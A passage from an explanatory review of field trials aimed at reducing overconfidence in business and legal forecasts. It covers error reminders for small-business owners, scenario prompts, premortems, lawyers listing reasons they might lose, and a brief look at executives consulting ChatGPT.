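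The surveys also suggest a kind of feedback that Bloom and colleagues didn't try, which is to show owners their own usual error. Among the 457 firms that made at least eight forecasts, some were consistently too optimistic and others consistently too pessimistic. A tenth of them forecast at least 51% too high on average, and another tenth at least 37% too low, with each error measured as a percentage of the average of the forecast and actual sales. Differences between firms' averages accounted for 30% of the variation in errors. With about nine forecasts per firm, chance alone would produce roughly 11%, so the adjusted share is about 21%. Subtracting her usual error might therefore help an owner about as much as the dashboard did, but she would need quite a few forecasts to estimate that error.

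### Reminding entrepreneurs of their own errors

Yang and colleagues came closer to this with their error reminder, which they tested on small firms in Utah from March 2021 to March 2022. Their preliminary November 2022 paper describes a trial with three randomly assigned groups. Every month, owners forecast their sales growth over the next four weeks and gave an 80% range. In the control group, the median forecast was 5 percentage points too high. When the researchers asked these owners how far off their last forecast had been, the median answer was zero.

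Each month, the reminder showed the second group their last error, so they didn't have to remember it. They then gave a reason for the miss and made their next forecast. The reminders did not make them less optimistic. Their overprecision seems to have fallen a little, but the drop wasn't statistically significant.

One possible reason is that the reminder covered only one month. An owner who learns that her forecast for May was 12 points too high can blame a bad month. She would find it harder to explain away forecasts that were too high in nine of the last twelve months, by 5 points on average. The trial therefore tested outcome feedback with accurate recall, not calibration feedback.

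Yang and colleagues think that once owners could no longer forget their errors, they blamed outside events instead. In the groups that saw reminders, owners who blamed outside events while the typical firm in their industry was beating its forecast also tended to over-forecast more. There was no such link in the control group. But owners in the control group explained the miss they remembered, and many remembered none, while the others explained the miss they had actually made. That difference could produce a link only in the groups that saw reminders, even if the reminders didn't change how anyone thought. The measure also identified only about 3% of answers in the control group, so it is weak evidence for the explanation.

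The third group got the reminders and a monthly exercise that the researchers call scientific learning. Owners described an idea that set their business apart from its rivals, the problems holding it back and two plans for solving them. They then wrote what would have to be true for each plan to work and how they could test it. The following month, the researchers asked whether the owners had run the tests.

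This exercise reduced overprecision by about 15% but made forecasts more optimistic by about 2.3 percentage points a month. Yang and colleagues suggest that writing about a distinctive idea encouraged owners to believe in it, while listing everything that had to be true reminded them how much they didn't know. The extra optimism faded over the year, but the reduction in overprecision lasted. A company that judged a similar exercise only by the width of its managers' ranges would consider it a success and might not notice that it was ordering too much stock.

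Two features of the analysis call for caution about the sizes of these effects. For most of it, the researchers treated owners' growth targets as forecasts, and an owner may set a high target to motivate herself or her staff. But the main results held up among owners whose target matched their best forecast. The researchers also judged each range against how much the firm's growth varied from month to month, although owners can foresee some of that variation. For example, a toy shop owner who knows sales will triple in December doesn't need a range wide enough to include both December and January. This comparison makes owners look more overprecise than they are, but it should affect all three groups equally.

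The trial doesn't support Yang and colleagues' further conclusion that owners who put more effort into testing their ideas became less optimistic. The researchers measured this effort as the amount owners typed about tests minus the amount they typed about ideas and plans. Most of the exercise concerned ideas and plans, so taking part almost certainly lowered this measure. The researchers then estimated the effect of testing by dividing the effect of the whole exercise by the change in the measure. The exercise increased optimism, and dividing an increase by a negative number gives a decrease, which looks like a benefit of testing.

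The published figures fit this explanation. For each point the whole exercise changed overprecision, it changed optimism by 0.68 points in the opposite direction. The estimates for testing have almost the same ratio, 0.67, with both signs reversed, because they are the same result in different units. The researchers randomly assigned owners to the exercise but not to its parts, so they can measure only the effect of the whole exercise.

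### Scenarios and premortems

The fourth trial by Bloom and colleagues is the largest workplace test of anything like a counterfactual prompt. The researchers surveyed economists, who expected the intervention to raise the share of forecasts accurate to within 10% by about 9 percentage points, and the training to raise it by 11. Neither had any detectable effect. Bloom and colleagues infer that neglecting extreme outcomes is not the reason owners forecast badly.

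The trial can't show whether thinking about high and low scenarios makes ranges wider, because owners in both groups described their lowest and highest likely sales before giving a range. One group did so just before making the single forecast and the other just after. The trial shows only that describing the scenarios first didn't noticeably improve that forecast. Even this is uncertain for bias, because the margin of error runs from a reduction of 4.5 points to an increase of 8.9, which includes an improvement as large as the one from the dashboard.

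Owners also filled in only numbers, so someone could write "$8,000, 10% chance" for her worst case without thinking about what would cause it. In laboratory studies, giving a probability for every outcome sometimes made people more confident, but writing down objections or information they lacked usually made them less confident.

In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein proposed in 2007, the people planning a project imagine before it starts that it has failed, and explain why. A team about to launch a kettle might suppose that a year later it has sold 3,000 units instead of 10,000 and shops have stopped ordering it. Each member would then write down what had gone wrong. The idea is that people find it easier to criticise a plan if they assume it has already failed, and that nobody looks disloyal for pointing out a flaw.

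No workplace trial seems to have measured how a premortem affects calibration. The exercise in Utah included a short version, which asked owners to suppose that they had missed next month's growth goal and give the most likely reason. Yang and colleagues found no separate effect of this question, but their method can't isolate one, for the same reason it can't isolate the effect of testing. Their version was also much weaker than Klein's, because an owner working alone could answer it in a few words and missing a monthly goal is a less vivid failure than a product that nobody buys.

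A proper trial would need more launches than most companies have. Suppose managers' 90% intervals normally contain actual sales 50% of the time, and a premortem would raise this to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, a company would need about 170 independent launches with a premortem and 170 without. If each manager forecasts three launches a year, the company would have to follow about 57 managers in each group for a year, then wait another year for the last sales figures. Several companies could run the trial together, or one company could start with monthly forecasts of existing products, which give results much sooner.

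### Lawyers who listed reasons they might lose

The best test of written objections in real work comes from law. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) reports on 481 American lawyers who each had a case they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months. Each lawyer named the minimum result that would count as a win, such as an acquittal or a certain sum for the client, and estimated the probability of achieving at least that. The researchers telephoned after the case ended to learn the outcome.

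The lawyers were 64% confident on average and reached their goals in 57% of cases. The most confident lawyers accounted for most of the overconfidence. Lawyers with more than ten years of practice were no better calibrated than the rest, so seeing more verdicts and settlements had apparently not helped much. Part of the reason may be that lawyers misremembered their goals. In the follow-up calls, 66% said they had achieved their minimum goal, including some whose results fell short of the goal they had originally stated.

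Before giving a probability, 212 of the lawyers had to list reasons why they might not reach their goal, and the other 269 did not. Mean confidence was 64.3% in both groups. In both groups, lawyers who were more than 60% confident were clearly overconfident.

The researchers randomly assigned lawyers to the two groups, but the groups didn't always do what the design intended. About 41% of the lawyers took part by telephone, so an interviewer could ask for reasons either before or after the probability. The rest filled in a paper questionnaire at a training seminar, where nobody could control the order of their answers, so the researchers left the question about reasons off the control group's forms. Lawyers who did get the question could still have written the probability first, in which case their reasons couldn't have affected it. Also, 18 lawyers in the group that had to give reasons gave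 none.

Dropout may also have affected the findings. The final results include only 481 of the 859 lawyers who made a prediction, mainly because courts postponed many of the trials. Random assignment makes two groups similar at the start, but they can become different if the prompt affects which lawyers stay in the study. For example, a lawyer who has just written down the weaknesses of her case might settle it early, which would make her more likely to have a result in time to be included.

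The study was also too small to rule out the effects found in the laboratory. Given how much the lawyers' estimates varied, the prompt could have lowered average confidence by as much as 3.6 percentage points without the study detecting it. That is a larger drop than even the full table of reasons produced in Koriat and colleagues' experiments. The results are therefore consistent with a small benefit from the prompt, but not with a drop in confidence large enough to remove most of the lawyers' 7.5 points of overconfidence.

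The groups differed only among lawyers who were less than 45% confident, who were too pessimistic unless they had listed reasons. Their average confidence was almost the same in both groups, at 26% and 28%, so the difference in calibration came from how many of them won. That was probably luck, because there were only 38 such lawyers in one group and 27 in the other.

### How far the lawyers resemble sales managers

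Like these lawyers, a marketing manager forecasts the outcome of her own work months ahead and can influence it. She also has to sound sure of it to other people, because she may lose the budget if she doubts her product, just as a lawyer may lose the client if she doubts her case. The lawyers are therefore a better guide to her than students answering quiz questions, who have no reason to defend their answers.

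Asking lawyers to write down the weaknesses of their cases may add little to what they already know, because the other side has usually set out its best arguments by the time a case is close to trial. If overconfidence comes from looking at only one side, the prompt can't do much to correct it in lawyers. A marketing manager has no one whose job is to argue that her product will fail, so the same prompt could lead her to reasons she hadn't considered. It might therefore work better for her than it did for the lawyers, but nobody has tested this.

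The kinds of reasons lawyers gave may apply more directly to marketing. More than a third of the lawyers named the facts of the case first, about a quarter named the judge or jury first, and only 3% first named the skill, preparation or experience of the lawyers on either side. A manager might similarly list a recession and a rival's price cut but not the possibility that she has set the price too high. A company could ask for at least one reason that involves the team's own decisions, which is also the kind of problem the team can fix.

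The lawyers gave the probability of reaching a goal they had chosen themselves, as a manager might give "a 70% chance of selling at least 8,000 kettles". This study, like the laboratory experiments on prompts, therefore can't show whether listing reasons would widen a range of likely sales.

### Consulting ChatGPT or colleagues

A manager could also get objections to her forecast from other people or from a chatbot. *Harvard Business Review* published an experiment in 2025 in which executives forecast a share price, consulted either ChatGPT or their peers, and then revised their forecasts. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their revised forecasts were worse than those of executives who talked to peers. This result fits the evidence that other people's disagreement can restrain a forecaster. But everyone forecast the same price, so the experiment had only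 one outcome, and a rise in that price could have made the optimistic group look better. The experiment also didn't test different ways of asking for advice. Asking a chatbot for three reasons why a sales forecast is too high may give a manager very different help from asking it how many kettles she will sell. ChatGPT has also changed a great deal since the experiment.
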